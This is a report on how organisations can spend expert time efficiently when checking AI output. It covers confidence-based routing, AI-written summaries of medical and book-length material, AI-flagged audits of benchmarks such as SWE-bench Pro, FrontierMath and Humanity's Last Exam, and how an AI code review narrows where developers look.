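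On Google DeepMind's full set of sentences, the AI did better than people, as with the hotel reviews. Routing gave people only the sentences where they did better than the AI, as with the birds, so their mistakes couldn't affect the rest. The meta-analysis has little evidence on dividing work in advance like this. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI, and their small average gain could have been due to chance.

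Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to how well teams performed, and suggested that researchers focus less on them. The fact-checking study complicates that advice. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict also made little difference on average there, but only because a large benefit offset a large harm, and few designers would want to treat that as no effect.

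The meta-analysis also found no significant difference between types of participant. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the analysis could have missed a real difference in how experts and crowd workers respond to AI.

#### When the AI is also better on the doubtful items

An AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, but a person may not do any better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, applied similar routing to questions from eight sources, including advanced science exams, long reading passages and conversations where someone might be lying. The AI was GPT-5-mini and the raters were again Prolific workers.

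Routing raised the AI's accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% to 69.3%. One reason was that the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Another was that unassisted people did worse than the AI even on the questions where it was least confident (28.4% correct, compared with 37.7%), so handing all of those questions to them would have added errors.

Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on these questions to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own. But most of the gain came from questions where one of the AI's suggestions was right. When the AI was wrong, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

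Real experts might change part of this result. The raters' majority answer was right only 12.5% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and a specialist in the subject would presumably do better. Specialists would be more useful on the questions they received, but they wouldn't help the AI pick the right questions to send. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026), a later study of eight datasets, found that routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI alone.

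### Choosing a threshold, a number of reviewers and a display

Before an organisation decides whether to route items by AI confidence, it needs experts to judge a sample from every confidence level without AI help. It can then see at which levels the experts are more accurate than the AI, and by how much. It should choose the routing threshold using one part of the sample and measure accuracy on another.

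A review team also has to decide how many people should judge each item. When Jain and colleagues' raters had evidence to work from, one rater got 75.1% of the 280 sentences right and a majority vote got 84.5%. At about 15 judgements an hour, one rater per sentence would take 19 hours and remove about 41 of the AI's errors, after subtracting any new mistakes. Five raters per sentence would take 95 hours and remove about 67. On average, the first 41 errors would take less than half an hour each to remove, and the next 26 almost three hours each. If other items are waiting for a first opinion, experts' time may be better spent on those than on a second or third opinion on the same item.

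The choice of display depends on how often the AI is right about the items people receive. If the accuracy rates for the 280 sentences held for other sentences, the evidence display would beat the reasoning-and-verdict display until the AI was right about 74% of the time. By about 76%, accepting the AI's answer without a human would beat both. Showing the verdict would therefore be the best option only in a very narrow range, which may not exist given the uncertainty in these figures. Experts would have different accuracy rates, but an organisation could do the calculation with its own experts' rates and repeat it as they improve or the AI changes.

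### The errors the AI is confident about

Routing by confidence can't correct the AI's confident errors. In the fact-checking study, the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people judged. The other 125, more than half, were above the confidence threshold, where the AI's verdict was final. Even if experts who made no mistakes had replaced the raters, accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

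Running the AI many times reveals errors that vary between runs, but not a mistake that it repeats every time, such as believing a popular myth that many websites present as fact. Asking an AI how sure it is can also fail to reveal mistakes. In a debate experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges that began with a mistaken view had average confidence scores above 84 but answered correctly less than a third of the time. In the same experiment, people's confidence rose as their accuracy did.

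An AI's confidence is a less reliable basis for routing on some tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system that accepts an AI judge's confident decisions and passes the rest to a stronger AI. When assessing prose without a reference answer, every judge tested was confident but did little better than guessing. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a minimum standard for routing that labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 should be right 85% of the time on the typical task. The measured accuracy fell short, though the margin of error includes 85%.

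Raising the threshold catches more confident errors, but experts must review many more sentences to remove each one. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above 0.62, so reviewers less accurate than that would add more errors than they removed if their verdicts replaced the AI's. An expert who got 90% of the 280 doubtful sentences right and 97% of the others would remove one error for every three or four doubtful sentences reviewed, but only one for every 22 of the others.

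Confidence also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. Checking the dose in a treatment plan may be worth an expert's time even if the AI is almost certain it is right, because a wrong dose could seriously harm the patient. An organisation can therefore send certain kinds of item to a person however confident the AI is. In other items, it will find errors the AI was confident about only if someone checks a sample of what the AI has accepted. In the fact-checking study, a random sample of 100 accepted sentences would have contained about eight such errors.

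## Using AI summaries to review long material

Routing reduces the number of items an expert has to judge, but a single item can still take hours if it is a hospital record, a book-length proof or the log of an AI agent's work. An AI summary can remove most of that reading, but it also changes which errors the expert can catch. An expert who uses a critic still reads the output and may notice what the critic missed. With only a summary, the expert can look up a statement that seems false, but if the summary leaves out a drug allergy, the expert may have no reason to look for one.

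### Judging summaries of summaries

OpenAI faced this problem early, when it tried to train GPT-3 to summarise whole books without paying people to read them. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used hourly paid reviewers who were fluent in English. Most of the books were novels, so the work required time but no specialist training.

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, so the team used a method called recursive summarisation.

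1. A program cuts the book into about 200 short sections.
2. The model summarises each section, with its summaries of earlier sections in view.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary remains. Most books needed four layers of summaries.

Reviewers trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two that it had written. They compared each summary only with the text it was written from, which was text from the book in the first layer and other summaries in later layers. Reading a full book took a reviewer more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took at least another hour. That is over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

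To test the finished summaries, two reviewers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries. The average was also much lower than the scores for any single layer, because mistakes from every layer accumulated in the final text. For example, if each of the four layers kept 90% of the important facts it received, reviewers would see a good summary at every step, but only 66% of the facts would reach the final summary.

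In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A reviewer working one layer up would have read that there was a proposal and had no reason to question it. Omissions could be just as serious. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also point out that a theme such as growing resentment can disappear if each detail that shows it is too minor to include in its section's summary.

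A person can use the saved layers to trace a stated fact back to its passage, but the layers don't point to facts the summary omits. The researchers would have liked reviewers to consult the book when the summaries were confusing, but this would have complicated their system. Newer models can read an entire book at once, without the layers, but someone who reviews only the final summary still can't tell what it omits.

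### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

Google has tested a medical version of this arrangement, with physicians as the reviewers. Its AMIE chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version, g-AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. g-AMIE interviews patients by text but must not give individual medical advice.

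After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four sections: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees the full chat, the note and the message side by side, and can edit the note and message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

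Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For each case, g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each conducted a separate interview. The researchers told the clinicians to follow the same ban on individual advice as g-AMIE and to write the same documents. The early-career physicians avoided giving individual advice in 71.7% of their cases, compared with 90% for g-AMIE and 91.7% for the other clinicians. Twenty physicians with more experience then oversaw the cases without knowing who had done the interviews, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

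| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct, according to an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Raters favourable about overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a physician's full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so a physician could oversee about 1.7 cases in the time of one full consultation. But the researchers didn't randomly assign physicians to oversight or full consultations, and typing to a patient may take longer than talking to one. Much of the saving presumably came from not having to interview the patient. No overseers worked from the chat alone, so the study doesn't show how much time the note saved. Overseeing g-AMIE took slightly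 longer than overseeing the clinicians, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

Raters judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, so the high acceptance rate is not a sign that oversight worked well. In 43.3% of cases, they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7%, that there was too little information to send one. They judged the decision appropriate in even fewer of the clinicians' cases, 40% for one group and 28.3% for the other.

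#### What the physicians' edits changed

The overseers' edits improved the diagnoses in only four of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made them worse in 13. Edits to the plan tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests but improve its follow-up recommendations.

Some of the decline may be regression towards the mean, since a draft that starts near the top of the scale has more room to fall. The overseers and raters may also have wanted different things. Overseers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by cutting its justification of the diagnoses, which could lower a note's rating while making it quicker to read. They also had no specific training in this kind of oversight. g-AMIE may also have already been better than the overseers at these cases. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people tended to lower the performance of an AI that was better than they were. Vedadi and colleagues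 didn't test the overseers alone, so their results can't show whether g-AMIE was better.

The overseers were good at correcting details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong. g-AMIE made these errors at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the rates of misremembering in the two clinician groups (14.3% and 21%). In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged gallbladder inflammation less likely. A physician who read only the note would have had little reason to disagree.

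Even an overseer who reads the full chat can't find the answer to an important question that nobody asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the case designers had listed, compared with 40% and 51.7% for the clinician groups, though a good doctor would not ask about every sign on the list.

### AI-written notes in real clinics

AMIE has since been used in a working clinic, in a different role. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their doctors then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses, which could help them prepare for the consultation but did not replace it.

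In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported having no chance to read the material before the appointment. Another physician watched every chat live, which took up expert time, although none of the chats had to be stopped. The planned outcomes did not include how long doctors spent reviewing AMIE's output. AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its top suggestion was right in only 56%, so a doctor in a hurry should read past the first suggestion. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a nationwide randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health as ongoing.

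Many doctors already sign notes that AI scribes draft by listening to consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information and invented patient identities. Some notes from telephone consultations presented the patient's history as the findings of a physical examination. The rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded, since a link to the patient's record would have filled these in. The audit covered drafts, so it doesn't show how many failures remain after a doctor's review. Doctors who took part in the consultation can at least compare the note with their memory of it, which g-AMIE's overseers could not do.

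The time savings from AI scribes are small. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a study of 99 clinicians in which documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but time spent on records after hours increased. In another study, of 332 physicians, time per note fell from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes. Neither study was randomised.

A summary saves time mainly when the expert can safely leave some of the source unread. Even a good draft may save no time if the expert has to verify every line. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only 8.3% of the content on average, but rated the effort as about the same as writing the reports themselves.

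### Searching the source for omissions

A second AI can compare the summary with the source and show the expert what may be missing. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for medical summaries. An AI model scores every source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. The system highlights sentences that seem important but missing from the summary. It also flags statements in the summary that the source doesn't seem to support.

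The user chooses an acceptable level of risk, and CARE sets its thresholds using documents with labelled errors. The main tests aimed for 95% confidence that the thresholds would leave, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions unhighlighted, though the share can be higher in individual documents. The labels came from GPT-5, which agreed with clinicians a little less well than two clinicians agreed with each other, so the guarantee depends on how well those labels identify what matters.

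The table shows how much an expert would have to check per document.

| Material | Summary sentences flagged as unsupported | Source sentences highlighted as omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 1.2 | 2.1 of 7.9 |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 3.7 | 15.2 of 52 |
| Hospital stays | 2.3 | 71.4 of 115.3 |
| Biomedical articles | 1.0 | 122.4 of 169.3 |
| Multi-note discharge records | 8.1 | 235.8 of 358.5 |

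Checking a summary for omissions takes far more reading than checking it for unsupported statements. With discharge records, the expert would have to read about two-thirds of the source, which defeats much of the purpose of the summary. GPT-5 labelled about 61% of the sentences in these records as important and missing from the summaries, but the summaries were about a tenth as long as the records and could hardly have included all of that. A stricter definition of importance would reduce the reading, but someone would have to decide which facts a summary can safely omit.

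Bedi and colleagues also ran a preliminary trial with 75 clinician reviews. Clinicians themselves found 50.4% of the omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, and review time did not increase. The paper's headline figure of 79.0% coverage with CARE appears to include omissions that CARE highlighted but the clinicians did not find themselves. A highlighted omission that the expert overlooks may go uncorrected, so 60.3% is the safer estimate of the benefit.

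### Reviewing thousands of outputs at once

Teams that test AI models may have thousands of short outputs to review instead of one long document. A researcher interviewed for *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) said that teams usually sample a few examples, "which is not very satisfactory." ExCritique gives reviewers an overview of the whole set by charting three automatic quality scores for AI explanations of answers to questions about images. Users can select a range of scores and open the examples within it.

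The experiment had 16 participants with machine-learning experience, 12 of them PhD students. Each spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style display of similar information, using a different dataset each time. Some needed time to learn what the scores meant. Questions such as what colour a shirt is don't require rare expertise.

| Average in ten minutes | Spreadsheet | ExCritique |
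|---|---|---|
| Examples opened | 5.56 | 6.25 |
| Examples with a potential issue | 1.69 | 2.44 |

Participants identified 44% more examples with potential issues when they used ExCritique, but the difference in how many examples they opened could easily be due to chance. ExCritique therefore seems to have helped mainly by leading them to more suspicious examples. The result is tentative because the plausible range for the gain runs from almost nothing to about 1.5 examples. Nobody independently checked the issues, which included doubts about the automatic scores as well as faults in the explanations.

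Reviewers who use scores to choose which examples to read may miss errors that score well. In one case, the AI incorrectly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic. One of the three measures gave the explanation a perfect score because it mentioned both animals, so a reviewer using only that measure would not have found the error. The other two scores were low, so a reviewer looking for disagreement between the measures would probably have found it.

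The experiment is weak evidence about tools for reviewing AI agents' transcripts. A misleading explanation can fit in a paragraph, but a reviewer may be able to spot an agent's mistake only by connecting actions hundreds of steps apart. A summary of each step could lose that connection, just as Wu and colleagues' section summaries lost a book's themes.

### Safeguards and their cost in time

**Links to the source** let an expert check each claim in a summary without searching for the relevant passage. Checking time grows with the number of claims. If a summary makes 40 claims and each takes 15 seconds to check, the expert needs ten minutes. The links can help the expert catch false or distorted statements, but not omissions. A tool can also mark the parts of the source that no claim links to, although in a long record that may be most of the text.

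Fixed fields can make some omissions visible. If every medical summary has a field for allergies, an empty one prompts the physician to check the record or ask the patient. Scanning a dozen fields takes less than a minute. However, the fields only cover facts the designer knew to ask for, and an AI may invent something to fill a gap, as the supposed examination findings from telephone consultations show. Fields should therefore allow "not asked" and "not examined" as answers, and the expert should check the source for any entry that could change the decision.

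**Reading a random sample of the documents in full** is the only one of these safeguards that can reveal omissions nobody anticipated. The expert should read each source before its summary, so that the AI's account doesn't bias their reading. The sample shows whether the summaries are good enough to rely on, but it doesn't correct the summaries of documents outside it.

If a fraction *p* of summaries have a serious omission, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries have none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An expert who reads 10 documents in full and finds no serious omissions in their summaries can rule out only rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 15% takes 19 documents, and ruling out rates above 5% takes 59.

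Suppose a full reading takes an hour and a review from the summary takes 20 minutes. For 1,000 documents, reviewing every summary and reading 59 documents in full would take about 392 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for reading everything. With only 100 documents, the expert would need to read about 45 in full to rule out a 5% rate of incomplete summaries, which would raise the total from 33 hours to 78. Summaries therefore save much less time on small batches if the expert needs strong evidence that they are complete.

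## Searching large collections for errors and sending experts only the flags

Random sampling is also useful when the task is to find the bad items in a large collection, such as the answer key of a test or a year of published papers. Experts don't have time to read everything, so an audit can divide the work as follows:

1. An AI model checks every item and flags those that seem to contain an error, ideally explaining what is wrong.
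2. Experts rule on every flagged item.
3. Experts also review a random sample of the unflagged items, to estimate how many errors the AI missed.

OpenAI used the first two steps when it searched "flawless" ChatGPT answers with CriticGPT, with contractors as the reviewers. Confidence-based routing also lets an AI choose what people read, but it makes the AI's verdict final for everything else, whereas an audit leaves the unflagged items as they were.

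### What 300 clean items can rule out

Suppose an AI checks 10,000 items and flags 800. Experts check those 800, plus 300 chosen at random from the other 9,200, so they make 1,100 checks instead of 10,000. They find no errors among the 300. The calculation used earlier for summaries, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the sample size, then gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of unflagged items with errors. Up to about 92 of the 9,200 unflagged items may therefore still contain errors.

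Whether that bound is good enough depends on how many errors the AI found. If 600 of the 800 flags were real errors, the AI found at least 600 of 692, so its recall was at least 87%. If only 80 were real, its recall could be as low as 80 of 172, or 47%. Reducing the bound from 92 errors to about nine would take a clean sample of 3,000.

One error in the sample of 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 145 errors. The calculation also assumes that experts recognise every error they read. If they catch only 70%, finding no errors in the sample rules out only rates above 1.4%, so the collection could still contain up to about 131 errors.

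The bound covers the whole collection, but errors may be concentrated in one part of it. If 920 of the unflagged items are about organic chemistry, the sample will include only about 30 of them, and a tenth of the organic chemistry items could still be wrong. An auditor who cares about a particular subject needs a separate sample from it.

Sampled items can take longer to review than flagged ones, because the expert doesn't know where to look. If a flag takes 10 minutes to check and an unflagged item takes 30, the 800 flags need 133 hours and the 300 sampled items need 150. The total, 283 hours, is still far below the 5,000 hours needed to read everything.

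### Audits of AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks that developers use to compare AI models. Mistakes in the answer key can make a good model look bad, or the reverse.

The best-documented audit is OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), which examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In these tasks, a model adds features to real software projects, and hidden tests check its code. An automated filter used each task's instructions, tests and model attempts to flag 286 tasks as potentially broken.

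OpenAI reviewed those 286 flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could open the project and run the tests investigated each task several times, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, which put the filter's measured precision at 70%. In the other, five experienced software engineers, trained for the job, reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, which put the measured precision at 87%.

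OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but it describes no check of the 445 unflagged tasks. If 5% of those were also broken, that would add about 22 broken tasks. If experts had reviewed a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks and found no problems, that would have ruled out a rate above about 5%.

Getting several opinions on each flagged task can cancel the savings from filtering. In the engineers' review, five opinions on each of the 286 flagged tasks came to 1,430 readings, almost twice as many as reading all 731 tasks once. The filter still saved 61% of the work compared with getting five opinions on every task.

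The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that checked too little of the requested feature, which let incomplete code pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. An audit that concentrates on failed attempts can easily miss such faults, because incomplete code that passes is not recorded as a failure.

#### FrontierMath

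The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems written by experts. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review.

The corrected version came out a month later. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% of them. When Epoch first released the benchmark, it estimated that only 7% of the problems had errors.

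In its notices, Epoch doesn't say who did the human review, how many problems the reviewers read or how many flags they rejected, so the AI's precision is unknown. The flags in May covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and Epoch corrected or removed 147. Even if every flag in May was right, roughly 30 of the faulty problems were not flagged then. Later AI checks or the human reviewers may have found these.

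Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher on the corrected version, though their ranking stayed similar. The errors had mostly made the models look less capable than they were.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the company used its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent subject experts. The audit found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

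Ríos doesn't report how many questions the experts saw or how often they overruled Crow, so the audit can't show how much expert time Crow saved. It is still good evidence that the answer key had serious problems. The benchmark's creators later did their own check and found an error rate of 18%. On a health-focused subset, counting expert disagreement differently raised the rate from 18% to 25%.

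The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who originally checked the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to verify the answer fully. The benchmark probably ended up with more wrong answers because its creators wanted questions that the best models would fail, and even a good model fails a question when the answer key is wrong.

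Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question with an answer, and 50 of the answers are wrong. If models solve 85% of the sound questions and the creators discard those, about 143 sound questions remain. All 50 faulty questions remain too, because no model gives the wrong answer that was marked as correct. Discarding the solved questions therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 26%.

#### Corrections that favour the models

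An AI can flag a wrong answer key by solving the problem itself and getting a different answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review of a mathematics benchmark flagged 16 potential problems, which the organisers emailed to the question writers. The writers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. Asking the writers was a good use of expert time because they already understood the questions.

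That review missed some errors, and the authors corrected four more answers during later testing. Three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers, but the fourth did not. A flag can therefore be right about an error even when the AI's proposed correction is wrong.

Auditors who check only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key will find errors in the key that lowered the model's score, but they will miss questions where the model and the key make the same mistake. Correcting only the errors they find raises the model's score and leaves some undeserved points in place. A random sample of unflagged questions can reveal these shared mistakes, provided it includes questions the model was marked correct on.

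### Errors in published mathematics

Mathematicians can use the same approach on research papers. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, describes one search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extract the main theorems from 793 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The model then looked for explicit counterexamples.

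| Most serious finding in the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intended meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified and classified by severity", but he doesn't say in his post whether people or another AI did this. The percentages should therefore count as errors the model reported, not errors that experts confirmed.

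He thinks the rate of major errors probably fell because more authors now check their papers with AI before posting them. He also suggests that AI may be worse at finding errors in arguments written by AI. Both explanations are plausible, but the later rate rests on only two papers, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

A counterexample is a convenient flag. If a theorem claims that every object of some type has a certain property, the expert only has to confirm that one object is of that type and lacks the property, and may not need to read the proof. But searching for counterexamples cannot find a faulty proof of a true theorem, so the papers in the first row may still contain serious errors.

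The model reported at least an edge case in 422 of the 656 earlier papers, or 64%. Sending all of those to experts would save little time, while sending only the papers with major findings would reduce the number to 39. The selection would then depend mostly on the severity label, which may be unreliable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a test of how well AI finds problems in mathematics papers, warns that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos. Both can involve only a couple of symbols. Experts should therefore also check a sample of the supposedly minor findings and of the papers with no findings.

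#### Two audits with human confirmation

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) comes closer to the full procedure. It compares AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with human ones. An AI judge flagged 29 proofs as wrong, and two of the study's authors, both with mathematical training, checked them all and confirmed 26 (90%). In the other three, the judge marked the AI's proof as incomplete because it left out a case that the human proof covered, although the proposition didn't ask for that case.

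The two authors also reviewed a random sample of proofs that the judge had classed as correct but using a different approach from the human version. They didn't sample the proofs that the judge had classed as differing only in level of detail, so their review provides no evidence about errors in those.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used AI to audit work that people had already reviewed. The researchers translated 50 theorems from the journal into computer-checkable form, reviewed the translations by hand, ran three AI audits on each, and checked the AI's findings manually. The audits revealed mistakes in 11 translations. They also showed that the original theorem in seven papers was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The paper doesn't report how many of the AI's findings were wrong, so the audits'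 precision is unknown.

Later work partly checks the 32 translations in which the AI found nothing significant. By 2 October 2026, AI systems from outside teams had produced accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Like OpenAI's Lean proofs, these do not show whether each statement matches the theorem in the journal.

### When flags save no expert time

The average expert time per confirmed error is

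minutes per flag ÷ precision

For an expert who reads items at random and recognises every error, it is

minutes per item ÷ share of items with errors

If checking a flag takes as long as reading an item, flags save time only when their precision, the share that are real errors, is higher than the collection's error rate. Suppose 1% of items are wrong and 20% of flags are real. An expert then finds an error for every five flags checked, compared with every 100 items read at random. At FrontierMath's error rate of 42%, an expert reading at random would find an error in every 2.4 problems. Perfect flags would reduce that to one problem per error, and flags with 20% precision would save no time.

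Low precision also produces long queues. Suppose the AI flags 7,000 of 10,000 items, and ruling on each flag takes 1.4 times as long as reading an unflagged item because the expert also has to follow the AI's argument. If the expert reads 300 unflagged items as well, the audit takes as long as 10,100 ordinary readings. Reading all 10,000 items without the flags would be slightly quicker and would leave nothing unchecked.

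#### Errors that are slow to confirm

Some errors take as long to confirm as to find. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and an expert who is told only that the official answer may be wrong might have to solve it from scratch. Such flags save time only by letting experts skip the unflagged problems. Proofs can take even longer to check. Scientific American reports that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, and a vague warning that the argument seems incomplete will hardly shorten that.

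An audit should therefore require the AI to supply evidence that is quicker to check than the original work, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a passage that contradicts the answer. Flags without such evidence can go into a separate queue so they don't delay the ones that are quick to check.

#### Disputes between experts

Disagreement adds work. If experts dispute half of the 800 flags in the earlier example and each disputed flag needs two more opinions, the number of checks on flags doubles to 1,600. More opinions may not settle a dispute, as with the one-fifth of the chemistry and biology answers that depended on interpretation.

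The organisers should decide before the audit what counts as an error and how many opinions an item can receive. If qualified specialists still can't agree on a benchmark question, the organisers should usually rewrite or remove it rather than seek more opinions, because it can't measure a model's accuracy fairly.

#### Real errors that reviewers fail to fix

Experts can also waste a correct flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The AI flagged benefit cases for human reviewers, and 80% of the flags were correct. In one version, reviewers checked only the flagged cases. In a combined version, they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

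| Change to the simulation | Jurisdictions meeting the target with flags only | With combined review |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 80% | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors instead of 80% | 17 | 24 |

Ordinary reviews could catch errors that the AI had missed, but not flagged errors that reviewers had failed to correct, because those cases received no further review. The failed attempts also used up reviewers' time. These are assumptions of a simulation, not measurements of real caseworkers, but an expert audit can have the same gap. If an expert wrongly dismisses a flag, the item appears to have passed both the AI's check and a human one. A second expert should therefore recheck a random sample of dismissed flags.

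## Keeping the expert's judgement independent of the suggestion

An audit that sends experts only the flagged items relies on them to reject wrong flags. An expert who uses a critic also has to notice the errors it missed. Anchoring can lead experts to accept a wrong suggestion or to search only where the AI pointed. A programmer who dismisses every false alarm can still overlook a bug in a function the critic never mentioned, and a test that counts only accepted false alarms won't reveal this.

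### Searching only where the AI pointed

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers who had an average of 11 years of programming experience. All but one were working professionals. They reviewed short Java and Python programs that needed no specialist knowledge, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs. About 70% of these problems made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating code, and the rest made it work incorrectly.

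The developers completed 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In one, they worked alone. In another, they started with a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. The third simulated a much better critic. The researchers wrote a review that listed every planted problem, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
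|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers starting from those reviews had kept all of these problems and found half of the rest, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with medians and because the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find. But it suggests that starting from GPT-4's list made developers worse at finding the problems it had missed.

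The developers given GPT-4's points still did some searching of their own. On average they kept 7.1 of those points and added nearly five, but few of the additions were planted problems. Most of the increase in reported problems came from minor ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other problems that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other problems that GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. In one comment that both raters considered minor, GPT-4 suggested adding explanations to code that was already clear. But it missed a critical bug in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

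Each developer commented on about as many lines with AI help as without it, but developers who had help tended to choose the same lines. For one program, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented. Three developers with GPT-4's review raised only three such issues. A team that assigns two people to important code may therefore get less from the second person if both start from the same AI review.

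The developers took longer on average in both AI conditions, although the differences could be due to chance. Developers with the complete review spent about 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those working alone, because even correct comments take time to understand and check.

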